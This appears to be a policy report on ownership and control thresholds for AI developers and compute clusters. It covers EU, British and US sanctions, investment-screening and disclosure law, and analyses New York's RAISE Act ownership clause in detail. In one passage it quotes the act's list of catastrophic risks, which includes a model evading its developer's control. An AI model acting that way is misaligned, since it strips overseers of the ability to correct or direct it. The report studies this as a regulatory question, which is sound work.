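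The British schedule counts a conditional right only if the condition has been met or the holder controls whether it is met. So a lender's right to vote after a default does not count until the default happens. The schedule does not name options or convertible notes. An investor that can convert at any time seems to control the condition, but it could argue that it has no voting rights at all until it converts.

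A rule can measure stakes on fixed dates or whenever someone buys. If the dates are quarterly, an investor could hold 30% for two months between them and never appear in a filing. The American and British laws instead apply when someone acquires a stake. Congress gave investors ten days to report after crossing the threshold. That was still the deadline for owners seeking control when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) amended its rules in October 2023, according to *Statement by Chair Gensler on Final Rules Regarding Beneficial Ownership* (Gensler, 2023).

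Rules based on acquisitions also have gaps. If an investor holds 24 of a company's 100 shares and the company buys back and cancels ten held by others, the investor's stake rises to 26.7% although it has acquired nothing. Under the British act a person gains control only by acquiring a right or interest, so this investor apparently has nothing to notify. Someone who passed 25% in 2019, before the act applied, also has nothing to notify until they pass 50%. The 1968 American act also exempted purchases of no more than 2% of a class within twelve months, so someone who bought slowly could pass the threshold without having to file this particular report.

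### Stakes held through other companies

Large investors usually hold a cluster or developer through other companies. Suppose Ms Adeyemi owns 50% of a holding company, which owns 50% of a cluster company.

The European Union multiplies the stakes down each chain of ownership, then adds the results for all the chains. Ms Adeyemi therefore holds 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, of the cluster company. That meets the new European threshold of at least 25%, but not the old one, which required more than 25%.

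OFAC's method instead passes a person's blocked status down the chain. If Ms Adeyemi is blocked, the holding company is blocked because she owns 50% of it. The cluster company is then 50% owned by a blocked company, so it is blocked too. If the chain continued through eight more companies, each 50% owned by the one before it, the last would still be blocked, even though her multiplied share of it would be under 0.1%.

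Cleary Gottlieb's *OFAC Issues New Guidance on Entities Owned by Blocked Persons* explains that if blocked persons together own less than 50% of a company, OFAC leaves that company's holdings out of the calculation. In the law firm's example, two blocked persons own 25% each of Company A, and the second also owns 45% of Company B and controls it. Suppose A and B each own 40% of a third company. OFAC counts A's 40%, because blocked persons own half of A, but ignores B's, so the third company is not blocked. Multiplying the stakes along each chain gives the second person 10% through A and 18% through B, or 28% in total, which is enough to cross a 25% threshold.

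Under the British act's variant, a person holds what a company holds only if they have a majority stake in that company, and the same applies at each further level. A majority stake can mean most of the votes, the right to appoint most of the board, or dominant influence in practice. Ms Adeyemi's 50% is not a majority, so unless she dominates the holding company in some other way, she holds none of the cluster company.

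| Structure | Multiplication | OFAC, if the person is blocked | British act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of a company that owns 50% | 25% | Blocked | Nothing |
| 49% of a company that owns 100% | 49% | Not blocked | Nothing |
| 51% of a company that owns 30% | 15.3% | Not blocked | 30% |

The British entries are for a person with no power beyond the votes attached to the stake. Neither multiplication nor the majority method is always stricter. Multiplication counts large investors in companies that somebody else may run, while the majority method counts people who run companies even when much of the money came from others.

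Disagreement over these methods has lasted for years within the EU alone. The European Banking Authority was asked whether the earlier directive called for multiplying the stakes or examining control along the chain. German practice examines control. According to Deloitte Legal, it requires a stake above 50% or comparable control at each level and does not permit multiplication. The new regulation requires multiplication, but it does not apply until July 2027, according to Hogan Lovells' *Changes in Beneficial Ownership rules under the new EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation*.

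### A pyramid with three levels

Multiplying ownership percentages along a chain of companies gives the worst results when each stake is a bare majority. Suppose Mr Osei owns 50.1% of Top, Top owns 50.1% of Middle, and Middle owns 50.1% of Base, which holds a cluster. Every share carries one vote, and a simple majority chooses each board.

Mr Osei chooses Top's board, which directs Top's votes in Middle, and Middle's board directs its votes in Base. He can therefore decide who runs the cluster. His economic share shrinks at every level:

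- Top: 50.1%
- Middle: 0.501 × 0.501 = 25.1%
- Base: 0.501 × 0.501 × 0.501 = 12.6%

With two levels, his stake would be just above a 25% threshold, and the third level reduces it to about half that threshold. A fourth level would reduce his stake to 6.3%, below a 10% threshold, and a fifth to 3.2%, below a 5% threshold.

The same calculation gives odd results for the other investors. A person who holds the remaining 49.9% of Base must appear in the filing, though Middle can outvote them on every ordinary decision. A person who holds the remaining 49.9% of Middle does not have to appear, because their share of Base is 24.9999%. A 25% rule based only on multiplication would therefore name just one individual, who does not direct the cluster.

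A pyramid also saves its owner money. The special-purpose company that leases chips to xAI bought them for $5.4 billion, using $1.9 billion of equity. If someone owned such a company through Mr Osei's structure, with each level funded only by its shareholders, they would contribute about $240 million, or less than 5% of the cost of the chips.

OFAC applies its method at every level of the pyramid, so if Mr Osei were blocked, Base would be too. The British act also covers him, because he has a majority stake in Top, Top has one in Middle, and Middle's 50.1% of Base therefore counts as his. European law covers him by adding a second test, for control. The European Union's *Article 53 Beneficial ownership through control* (2024) applies that test at each level, and *Article 54 Coexistence of ownership interest and control in the ownership structure* covers people who control a company that has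 a direct stake in the one filing. Mr Osei controls Middle, so the filing should name him regardless of his 12.6% share.

### Where 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% come from

The 5% threshold was originally 10%. In the 1960s an investor could quietly buy a large part of an American listed company before other shareholders knew that someone was seeking control. In 1967 testimony that Gensler quotes, the SEC's chair, Manuel Cohen, complained that existing law "does not give the public stockholders adequate information" about such purchases. Congress responded with the Williams Act, which applied to anyone with more than 10% of a class of shares. In 1970 Congress lowered the threshold to more than 5%.

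The report warned other investors that someone might be trying to influence or take over the company, which explains why the threshold is far below a majority but not why it is 5% rather than 4% or 7%. The act gives no reason for its original 10%, and Congress halved that figure less than three years later. Senator Williams, after whom the act is named, later proposed that the SEC study whether to lower or otherwise change the 5% threshold (Williams, 1977). National Law Review's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rules* (2025) still describes the test as more than 5% of a registered voting class.

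Anti-money-laundering law is the main source of the 25% threshold. A bank has to find the individuals behind each corporate customer, and it may have millions of customers, so a high threshold keeps the work manageable. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets the international standards, has long given 25% as an example of a suitable threshold, and European law adopted it, though neither treats it as right for every company. KG Legal reports that the European Commission may lower the threshold to 15% for high-risk sectors, possibly including mining, in further legislation due by July 2029. A government could justify a lower threshold for frontier AI than for ordinary companies because the work would cover only a handful of developers.

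American sanctions block property in which a listed person has an interest, so businesses needed to know when such a person had an interest in a company's property. In February 2008, OFAC announced that it would presume an interest when the person owned 50% or more of the company, according to White & Case. Under this 50% rule, a company can be blocked without appearing on any published list, and its trading partners have to check its ownership to find out. The Commerce Department later adapted the method for its export Affiliates Rule.

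### The British duty to notify AI acquisitions

The National Security and Investment Act applies a 25% threshold directly to AI companies. A buyer must notify the government and wait for approval before completing certain acquisitions in 17 sensitive areas of the economy, including AI, computing hardware and data infrastructure. The duty arises when the buyer's shares or votes cross one of the act's thresholds, the lowest of which is more than 25%, or when its votes allow it to pass or block any class of resolution. Gaining only "material influence" over a company's policy does not trigger the duty, though ministers can still call in the deal for review.

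If Northgate Compute operated in Britain and fell within one of the 17 areas, Ms Ruiz would have needed approval to buy her 30%. Harrow, with 70%, could buy another 4% without notifying anyone but would need approval to reach 75%. A 20% stake, like Meta's in the Hyperion joint venture, would not require notification on the basis of shares alone.

Mondaq's *The National Security And Investment Act 2021* explains that a deal completed without the required approval is legally void. The act also allows prison sentences of up to five years and, for businesses, penalties of up to £10 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

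The duty has no compute or turnover threshold, so a small AI company can fall under it just as a frontier developer can. The UK Government has accepted that the AI definition is too broad. In March 2026 it promised, in *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), to limit the definition to companies that create or modify AI systems, leaving out most that only use them. Some respondents had asked for a threshold based on computing power, but the government's listed changes for AI do not include one. Computing hardware will move into a new semiconductor category. The government had also proposed to bring all data centres run by third parties into the data infrastructure category.

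These changes need secondary legislation. According to a Mondaq article that includes figures for the year to March 2026, the government had not yet laid this legislation before Parliament, and the changes should take effect later in 2026. The original 17 definitions apply until then.

The government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, of which 1,135 were mandatory, according to National Law Review's *Fifth NSI Act Annual Report*. It made nine final orders, eight imposing conditions on a deal and one prohibiting a deal. The Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026) says that 95.6% of the notifications reviewed went through without further action.

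The threshold brings deals to officials' attention, but ministers appear to rely far more on the buyer's identity than on the size of the stake when deciding which deals to call in. The National Law Review reports that buyers associated with China featured in about 2% of accepted notifications but about 30% of called-in deals. Data infrastructure accounted for three of the nine final orders.

Under the act, buyers must notify the government of a purchase and wait for permission, so the duty is closer to licensing than to registration. Because the notices cover only purchases, they would not provide a list of everyone who now owns more than 25% of a British AI company.

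### The case for a fixed percentage

The argument for percentage thresholds is that they give definite answers, cost little to comply with, are easy to enforce, and identify the people officials need to know about.

Percentage thresholds have the advantage of certainty, provided that the law specifies how to count ownership. Two lawyers with the same complete share register should agree on whether someone owns 25%, but they can reasonably disagree for months about whether an investor has "influence". European lawyers agreed on the number but not on whether to multiply percentages along a chain of ownership. A rule for AI developers would need to specify the measure of ownership, the treatment of convertible notes and the method for counting indirect stakes, which takes perhaps a page of drafting.

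A 25% threshold saves less work than it seems to, because it limits the number of names in the filing but not the number of owners the filer must investigate. Suppose three funds each own 15% of a developer, and one woman owns 60% of each fund. No fund reaches 25%, but she holds 9% through each and 27% in total. A filer that stopped searching at every holder below 25% would miss her. OFAC's method lets a filer ignore the holdings of any company in which blocked persons own less than 50%, but it also requires adding up the stakes of unrelated blocked persons, which creates more work. The law firm Akin Gump made this point in the title of its 2014 client alert, *New Sanctions Guidance Increases Due Diligence Burden on Companies*.

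The cost of identifying owners also matters less for frontier AI than for banking. Commerce expected its 2024 rule to cover at most 15 companies, all with legal departments. Even if each company ran an expensive search, the total cost would be small, so a government has no strong reason to copy the 25% threshold that suits a bank with millions of customers.

Percentage thresholds are easier to enforce because an official only has to compare a filing with the ownership records, not prove what an investor said to the chief executive. Banks and suppliers can make the same check, which is how OFAC gets private companies to apply its rule. Companies still make mistakes. The British government received 42 applications in 2025–26 to validate deals after the fact, although some of those buyers may have got the percentage right and misjudged whether the target's business fell within the 17 areas.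 The check also depends on honest records, and an investor who splits a stake among friends can stay below any threshold.

The fourth premise, that a large stake goes with power over the company, is the easiest to dispute. Mr Osei has 12.6% of Base and directs it, while another investor with 49.9% loses every ordinary vote. Meta has 20% of the Hyperion venture and runs the site. In a company with thousands of small shareholders, a holder of 15% may in practice choose the board. Officials who administer percentage rules seem to agree that stakes are an incomplete guide to power. OFAC advises Americans to be cautious about companies that a blocked person controls without owning a majority, and in some sanctions programmes it blocks companies on the basis of control as well as ownership.

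In some ownership structures, a percentage threshold can be set low enough to include the powerful, though it may include others too. A 5% threshold would name Mr Osei, along with up to 17 other people who might have no influence. Those extra names are useful to a competition authority that wants to know about large investors, but mostly irrelevant to an official checking whether a foreign party directs a cluster. Lowering the threshold further would still not reveal a lender, a chip supplier or a licensee that owns no shares.

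## New York's ownership disclosure rule for frontier developers

From 1 January 2027, section 1428 of New York's General Business Law will require the largest AI developers to file a list of their owners with the state before building or running a frontier model there (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). The reporting threshold is 5% ownership for private companies and 50% for publicly traded ones.

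Section 1428 is part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The ownership clause in the final version is also not specific enough.

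### Who has to file

The rule requires a "large frontier developer" to file. The amended act defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A research subsidiary with no sales of its own can therefore be large if its affiliates' revenue exceeds that amount.

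A company based outside New York may still have to file. The act covers models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Accredited New York universities doing academic research are exempt, as is Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium.

The revenue floor leaves out start-ups that have raised a lot of money but sold little. Suppose such a start-up rents H100s at $2 an hour and runs them at 40% of full speed. A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million, which a well-funded start-up could pay before it had a product. It would not have to name its owners until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. An investor's revenue would count toward that floor only if the investor controlled the start-up.

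The bill that Hochul first signed would probably have covered this start-up. It defined covered developers by their compute spending, with a threshold of $100 million for a frontier model, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Hochul had the spending test replaced with a revenue test to match California's law. A revenue floor makes sense for the act's heavier duties, such as writing and publishing a safety framework, which could burden a small company, but it makes less sense for disclosing shareholders, because a start-up's lawyers already keep a list of them. A large investor can also direct a young company with two or three major backers more easily than it could direct Google.

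### What the statement contains

The developer must give its legal identity and trading names, the address of its main office and of each New York office, and three contacts who can answer officials' questions. It must also list its owners under one of two clauses, or possibly both:

- **The 5% clause** applies if the developer or its ultimate parent is "a privately or closely held company". The developer lists everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did so at any time in the previous five years.
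- **The 50% clause** applies if the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded. The developer lists everyone who beneficially owns 50% or more of it, with no list of former owners.

This is already more than the Commerce Department's 2024 draft would have collected. In the invented example, Tarn Models would have to name its parent, Pell Group, under either clause.

The five-year history could be long because each funding round shrinks earlier investors' percentages. A fund that held 6% in 2023 and holds 3% today belongs on the list of former owners. Officials could use the history to find a foreign investor that sold its entire stake shortly before the law took effect.

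Section 1428 requires only names in both lists, not the size of each stake, the owner's nationality or the date a former owner left. An official looking for foreign control might therefore have to find out separately where an unfamiliar fund is based and whether it holds 5% or 45%. The Department of Financial Services (DFS), the state's bank and insurance regulator, could require these details without new legislation, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office" that administers the act.

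A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the reported information changes materially or if "ownership of the frontier model is transferred". The act does not specify how many days the developer has to renew after such a change, or whether a new 5% shareholder is a material change. The transfer requirement is odder because the statement does not record who owns the model. A developer that sold one of its models would have to file again, but the new statement could accurately be identical to the old one.

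### Terms without definitions

The act defines 16 terms but not "beneficially own." The phrase could have the same meaning as in federal securities law, which focuses on the power to vote or sell shares. If it covered only individuals, as in some other laws, Tarn would have to look past Pell to the individuals who own it.

New York's LLC Transparency Act already defined a beneficial owner as anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or owns or controls at least 25% of it, according to Mondaq's *New York LLC Transparency Act Takes Effect With Limited Scope*. That definition would need changes to fit section 1428 because it includes its own 25% threshold. The act will not fill the gap either, because it currently applies only to limited liability companies formed outside the United States.

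The act also doesn't define "interest", so it is unclear whether to count shares, votes or rights to profit. It doesn't explain how to treat convertible notes or stakes held through other companies either. Convertible notes can involve very large sums. Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, mainly because of a non-cash charge on its convertible notes, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A private developer with notes on that scale could produce quite different 5% lists depending on whether it counted them.

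The act contains a partial rule on aggregation. Its definition of "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", so funds that coordinate their votes could count as one owner. The definition is limited to nongovernmental bodies. That probably doesn't affect the list of current owners, which covers "persons or entities". But the list of former owners covers only "persons", so a foreign ministry that held shares directly and then sold them might not have to appear on it.

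The clause also says "such owner" where it apparently means the developer. A literal reading could extend the five-year history to former owners of the developer's owners, which would require a much larger search. The mistake looks like a leftover from another draft, and DFS can correct the reading by rule.

### Subsidiaries of listed companies

Google is a private subsidiary of Alphabet, a listed company, so it meets the conditions of both clauses. The text does not settle which one prevails.

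Google could argue that the 50% clause is an exception for listed groups, because anyone who owns 50% of a company also owns 5% of it, and a developer that had already listed its 5% owners would add nothing by listing its 50% owners. DFS could answer that the 50% clause still has a purpose for companies such as Meta, which is listed and has no parent. DFS's reading fits the wording better, but the drafters clearly wanted listed groups to disclose less, and Google's reading serves that aim.

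The dispute matters little for Google, which must name Alphabet either way. If DFS counts indirect stakes, Google might also have to name some of Alphabet's largest shareholders under the 5% clause.

It matters more for xAI, whose owner, SpaceX, listed its shares in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If xAI files as a private subsidiary under the 5% clause, it must name every investor who held 5% of xAI before SpaceX bought it. Under the 50% clause, it could name only SpaceX, unless Elon Musk's stake in SpaceX gives him half of xAI indirectly.

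### What a stock-market listing does to the list

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, six weeks before the law takes effect. The company sold them at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.1 trillion based on the shares then outstanding, or $1.5 trillion counting all options and similar rights. The Tech Portal reports that Amazon and Google each held stakes worth more than $100 billion at that price. Each therefore owned at least 9% of the company based on outstanding shares, or nearly 7% counting options and similar rights.

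Anthropic would have had to name Amazon and Google as a private company, but as a listed one it has to name only holders of 50% or more, and neither is close to that. It also no longer has to list former owners. Officials worried about concentration of power would lose the two names they most wanted, even though neither investor had sold a share.

Anthropic's seven founders hold, through a company called Founder LLC, a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes. If "interest" means votes, Anthropic must name Founder LLC, or perhaps the founders, but if it means shares, Anthropic might have no one to name. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors but holds only one share, so it could easily fall below a percentage threshold.

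Founder LLC could also make the longer list necessary. It is a private company with most of the votes, so DFS might treat it as Anthropic's "ultimate parent", another term the act doesn't define. The 5% clause would then apply, and Anthropic would have to list Amazon and Google. Anthropic could reply that Founder LLC cannot choose most of the board and so should not count as a parent.

OpenAI is still private, so its list should include Microsoft, with 27%, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that held about 26% after the company restructured in October 2025, and any other investor with 5% or more. If OpenAI went public and nobody held half of its shares, all these names could come off the list.

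| Developer | Status in late November 2026 | Names under the 5% clause | Names under the 50% clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private | Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation and any other 5% holder, plus former ones | Does not apply |
| Anthropic | Listed | Applies only if Founder LLC is its "ultimate parent"; would then include Amazon and Google | Founder LLC or the founders if votes count; possibly nobody if shares count |
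| Google | Private subsidiary of a listed company | Alphabet, and perhaps Alphabet's largest shareholders | Alphabet |
| Meta | Listed | Does not apply | Mark Zuckerberg if votes count, since he holds most of them; otherwise nobody |
| xAI | Part of a listed company | SpaceX, xAI's large investors before the sale, and perhaps SpaceX's largest shareholders | SpaceX, and possibly Musk |

### How far federal filings fill the gap

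The 50% clause loses less information than the table suggests, because investors who cross the federal 5% threshold in a listed company must already report publicly. Their reports include the size of the stake and the holder's citizenship, neither of which New York requires. A listed company must also name its large voting shareholders in its prospectus and annual shareholder documents. DFS can use these disclosures to identify, for example, an investor with 8% of Meta's voting shares.

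Some owners fall outside both systems. An investor with only non-voting shares does not have to file a federal ownership report, however large its stake. If Amazon or Google held part of its Anthropic stake in non-voting shares, federal reports could understate that stake, and New York would not require it to be reported. Federal law also has no equivalent of the five-year list, although old filings stay public and an official could compile a list from them by hand.

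New York's list is therefore most useful for private developers, whose investors don't have to file such reports. Among the five companies in the table, this applies mainly to OpenAI. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* similarly describes the duty as a request for ownership information from private and closely held companies.

### Clusters and weights

Section 1428 covers the owners of developers. A company that owns a cluster but trains no models on it is not a frontier developer, so the Hyperion joint venture and the Valor company that leases chips to xAI do not have to file. Valor might still appear in xAI's statement as a SpaceX shareholder, but the statement would not show that it also holds title to chips that xAI uses.

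In the invented example, the revenue of Tarn's affiliate, Northgate Compute, would count towards the $500 million threshold that makes Tarn a large developer. But Tarn would not have to name Northgate, whose cluster it uses, or Northgate's investor, Ms Ruiz.

The rule also does not cover those who only buy or host model weights. Someone who buys a finished model, or receives a copy under licence, has not trained it with 10^26 operations and so does not become a frontier developer. OpenAI's statement would list Microsoft as a shareholder but would not mention Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models. The renewal rule for transferred models suggests that the drafters considered sales, but only the seller has to file again, and it does not have to identify the buyer.

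DFS could add questions about who holds the weights and who owns the clusters a developer uses. Section 1428 lets it decide what information the statement must contain, and section 1429 lets it write rules to implement the act. DFS would find it harder to require statements from cluster owners, because the act imposes the duty only on developers.

### Costs, publication and penalties

Large developers must pay for the scheme in "pro rata shares", but the act does not specify whether those shares are equal or based on revenue. If they are equal, a company just above the $500 million threshold would pay as much as Google. Payment is also a condition of operating, so a developer that filed a correct statement but did not pay would be breaking the law.

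The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. It is unclear whether it may also publish the owners' names. The exclusion of contact details suggests that the list may include more than developers' names, since otherwise the exclusion would be unnecessary. A journalist may also be able to obtain an ownership statement under New York's freedom of information law. The act exempts incident reports and certain risk assessments from that law, but not ownership statements. To keep its statement private, a developer would have to rely on the law's general exceptions, such as the one for commercial secrets.

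A developer that fails to file, or fails to correct false information, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. Over a year this comes to $365,000, or 0.07% of revenue for a company at the $500 million floor. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1,000 every half second.

The attorney general can seek much larger penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, when a large developer fails to "publish or transmit" a required document. A developer must "file" an ownership statement, which is arguably a kind of transmitting, but a developer facing the larger penalty would dispute that. National Law Review treats the daily penalty as a separate enforcement provision.

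Even the larger fines are small for these companies. The ban on operating without a current statement is in theory a stronger deterrent, but section 1428 gives the office no express power to shut a model down. It also doesn't let the office reject a developer because of who owns it, so despite the ban, the scheme is a form of registration.

An honest developer could still break the rule by mistake. The act protects good-faith statements about catastrophic risk, but not statements about ownership. It also does not require shareholders to tell a developer who ultimately owns their stakes. If Brook Nominees held 30% of a developer and refused to name Ms Ruiz, the developer would have to file without knowing whether its list was correct.

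### Registration so far

The new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). It opened an online registration portal on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

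According to National Law Review, DFS has told large developers to register by 1 January and set quarterly deadlines for their summaries of risks from internal model use. Neither instruction resolves the problems in the ownership clause. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how officials would act against a developer that did not register.

The portal opened nine days before Anthropic's listing. If Anthropic had registered during those nine days, it would have filed as a private company and named Amazon and Google. It could then have treated the listing as a material change and filed a replacement statement that omitted them.

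### Federal pressure and other states' laws

Hochul signed the original act days after President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation. An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law, which would take an overriding act of Congress or a court ruling. The Trump administration wants a single federal AI law to replace differing state laws, and Mondaq describes New York's act as in tension with that effort. In late November 2026, New York was still preparing to apply its law on schedule.

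The act allows DIGIT to let developers report safety incidents under an equivalent federal standard, as Davis Polk notes. It gives DIGIT no such power over ownership statements, so a developer that already reports its shareholders to a federal agency must still file with New York.

New York took its size thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million from California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. The two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California does not require developers to name their owners. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, has similar safety duties and adds independent audits. The Paypers' summary of it mentions no ownership statement, so officials in California and Illinois would probably have to ask New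 York who owns a developer such as OpenAI.

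## Tests of control

A control test applies to anyone who can decide what a company does, whatever percentage they own. It would cover a body like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose most of the company's directors with a single share. Laws that use control tests differ on how much power counts as control, whether unused power counts, and who makes the assessment.

### Where control comes from

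Control usually comes from votes. A shareholder with most of the votes can normally choose the directors, who appoint the chief executive and approve the budget. An investor with few votes can get the same result from a contractual right to appoint most of the directors. A veto is weaker, because its holder can only stop the company from acting. Still, managers who need an investor's consent for every budget will usually find out what that investor wants before they write one.

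A person or firm can also control a company without owning shares in it. A company may hand its daily decisions to another firm by contract. Lenders often forbid a borrower to sell major assets without permission, and they may be able to take those assets after a default. A supplier may have control without any special legal right if its customer cannot buy elsewhere.

The invented companies from earlier sections could provide an example of each source.

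| Source of control | Who might have it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Harrow, with 70% of Northgate's shares | Pass ordinary resolutions and choose directors |
| Appointment rights | Ms Ruiz, if a side agreement lets her appoint three of Northgate's five directors | Choose the management, although Harrow has more votes |
| Veto | Ms Ruiz, if the budget needs her consent | Block an expansion of the cluster |
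| Contract | An outside firm that runs the cluster for Northgate | Decide which jobs run and when |
| Debt | A bank that lent Northgate the price of its chips | Take the chips after a default |
| Dependence | Northgate, if Tarn can't rent enough chips elsewhere | Press Tarn to accept its terms |

### Unused power and shared power

Control tests often cover people who could direct a company but never have. In foreign-investment law, the U.S. Code's *Authority to review certain mergers, acquisitions, and takeovers* defines control as the power to decide important matters, "whether exercised or not exercised". A test that counted only exercised power would miss a shareholder whose wishes managers follow without instructions. It would also let an investor stay off the register by waiting until after the filing date to use its power.

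The drawback of counting unused power as control is that it is harder to prove. An investor who gives orders leaves a record in emails and board minutes. An unused legal right appears in a contract, but unused informal influence may leave no record.

If two founders each have half the votes, either can block a resolution, but neither can pass one alone. An official who wants to know who could stop a project therefore needs both names, but might still conclude that neither founder directs it, or that they do so only together.

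Global Sanctions' *EU Court of Justice judgment on ownership and control* (2026) describes a case in which Lithuanian banks froze a local company's funds because a sanctioned Belarusian held half its shares. The European Union's Court of Justice ruled that a 50% stake creates a presumption of control, which the company can try to rebut. By contrast, the ownership test in British sanctions law requires more than 50%.

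### "Affiliates" in the New York and California laws

The New York State Legislature's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries. California's AI law has the same wording, according to the copy on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. Neither law defines "control".

In New York this gap can determine who has to file, because a developer's revenue for the $500 million test includes its affiliates' revenue. Suppose a start-up has trained a model above the compute threshold and had $50 million in revenue last year. An investor with $20 billion in revenue owns 9% of the start-up and can veto the dismissal of its senior executives. The start-up is a large frontier developer and must disclose its owners if that veto amounts to control, but not if control requires a majority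 of votes. The start-up makes the first judgement on this when it decides whether to file.

A broad definition of control would also create very large groups of affiliates. If Google's stake in Anthropic and its contracts with the company counted as control, Anthropic would be an affiliate of every company Google controls. A rule that added affiliates' clusters together to stop owners from splitting projects would then treat Google's and Anthropic's clusters as belonging to one group, even though the two companies compete.

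The Department of Financial Services could define "control" by regulation. It would need to limit the definition to affiliates, because the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also uses the word for a developer's power over its own model, as when it lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" among the catastrophic risks.

### Control in American foreign-investment review

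The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. Its test for control has no minimum ownership percentage. The law firm Pillsbury calls the approach "functional" and says the committee looks for foreign control throughout an investor's ownership chain.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 800.208 Control* defines control as the power to determine, direct or decide important matters affecting a company. That power can come from votes, board seats, special shares, contracts, informal arrangements to act together, or "other means". The regulation then lists ten kinds of important matter, several of which fit an AI developer closely:

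- selling, leasing or pledging its principal assets, including intangible ones such as model weights
- closing, moving or substantially altering its research facilities
- entering into or ending significant contracts, such as one for compute
- setting policy on confidential technical information
- appointing or dismissing staff who have access to critical technology

The regulation also gives worked examples, which show how little the size of a stake can matter.

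| Stake | Other rights | Control? |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Sole authority over a partnership, as its general partner | Yes |
| 7% | Can terminate the company's significant contracts | Yes |
| 9% | Can veto important decisions, including the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
| 13% | One of seven board seats and standard minority protections | No |
| 20% | Two standard minority protections and an irrevocable promise to stay passive | No |
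| 49% | None, as a limited partner | No |

Investment funds own much of the hardware used for AI, and they are often limited partnerships. If two limited partners each owned 49% of a fund but the general partner made all the decisions, a 25% ownership threshold would cover the limited partners and miss the general partner. If the limited partners could veto major investments and choose who represents the fund on company boards, all three partners would have control.

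In another pair of examples, an American owns half of a company and five foreign investors own 10% each. The five control the company if they have an informal arrangement to vote together, but not if they have no arrangement, even though the shareholder register would be identical in both cases.

"Standard minority protections" are rights that protect the value of an investment without letting the investor run the company. They include a right to buy new shares to avoid dilution and a veto over the sale of "all or substantially all" of the company's assets. If a small AI developer's only valuable asset is one set of weights, a veto over selling them could count either as a minority protection or as power over a principal asset, which is a sign of control. Regulators who copied this definition into an AI reporting rule would need to specify which reading applies.

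American officials can review foreign investments that give the investor control and some that don't. Separate provisions cover passive stakes of 10% or less.

### Control in British sanctions law

When Britain sanctions someone, it freezes their assets and those of any company they own or control, whether or not the company appears on the sanctions list. Regulation 7 of the Russia sanctions rules sets two conditions, either of which is enough. The first is met if the person holds more than 50% of the shares or votes, or can appoint or remove most of the directors. The second is met if it is reasonable to expect that the person could, if they chose, get the company's affairs run as they wish "in most cases or in significant respects", by whatever means.

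The second condition therefore requires predicting something that may never have happened. HM Treasury's *Ownership and Control Test in UK Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2026) calls this "hypothetical control" and gives the example of a sanctioned founder who transfers all his shares to three associates and resigns as director. The associates run the company without consulting him, but an earlier deed still lets him replace most of the directors at any time by written notice.

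The founder plainly has control, but the example doesn't show why the second condition is needed, because a right to appoint or remove most of the board already meets the first. The harder case is the same founder without the deed, whose associates might obey him out of loyalty or fear.

#### One Russian bank, three answers

English judges have reached different conclusions about who controls one bank, National Bank Trust. It and another Russian bank were suing four members of the Mints family in London for about $850 million. Russia's central bank owned 99% of National Bank Trust. Britain had not put National Bank Trust itself on its sanctions list, but the defendants argued that sanctions still applied to it because two people Britain had sanctioned, President Putin and the central bank's governor, controlled it.

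The High Court judge disagreed and read the rule as excluding power that someone has only through political office, because otherwise Putin might control every company in Russia. In the Court of Appeal, Sir Julian Flaux found no such exception in the wording (*Mints v PJSC National Bank Trust*, 2023). In his view, the second condition covers anyone who "calls the shots", and Putin "could be deemed to control everything in Russia". He wrote that if that result was absurd, the government and Parliament should change the rule. The two other judges agreed with him, but the banks won on other grounds, so this part of the judgment didn't bind later courts.

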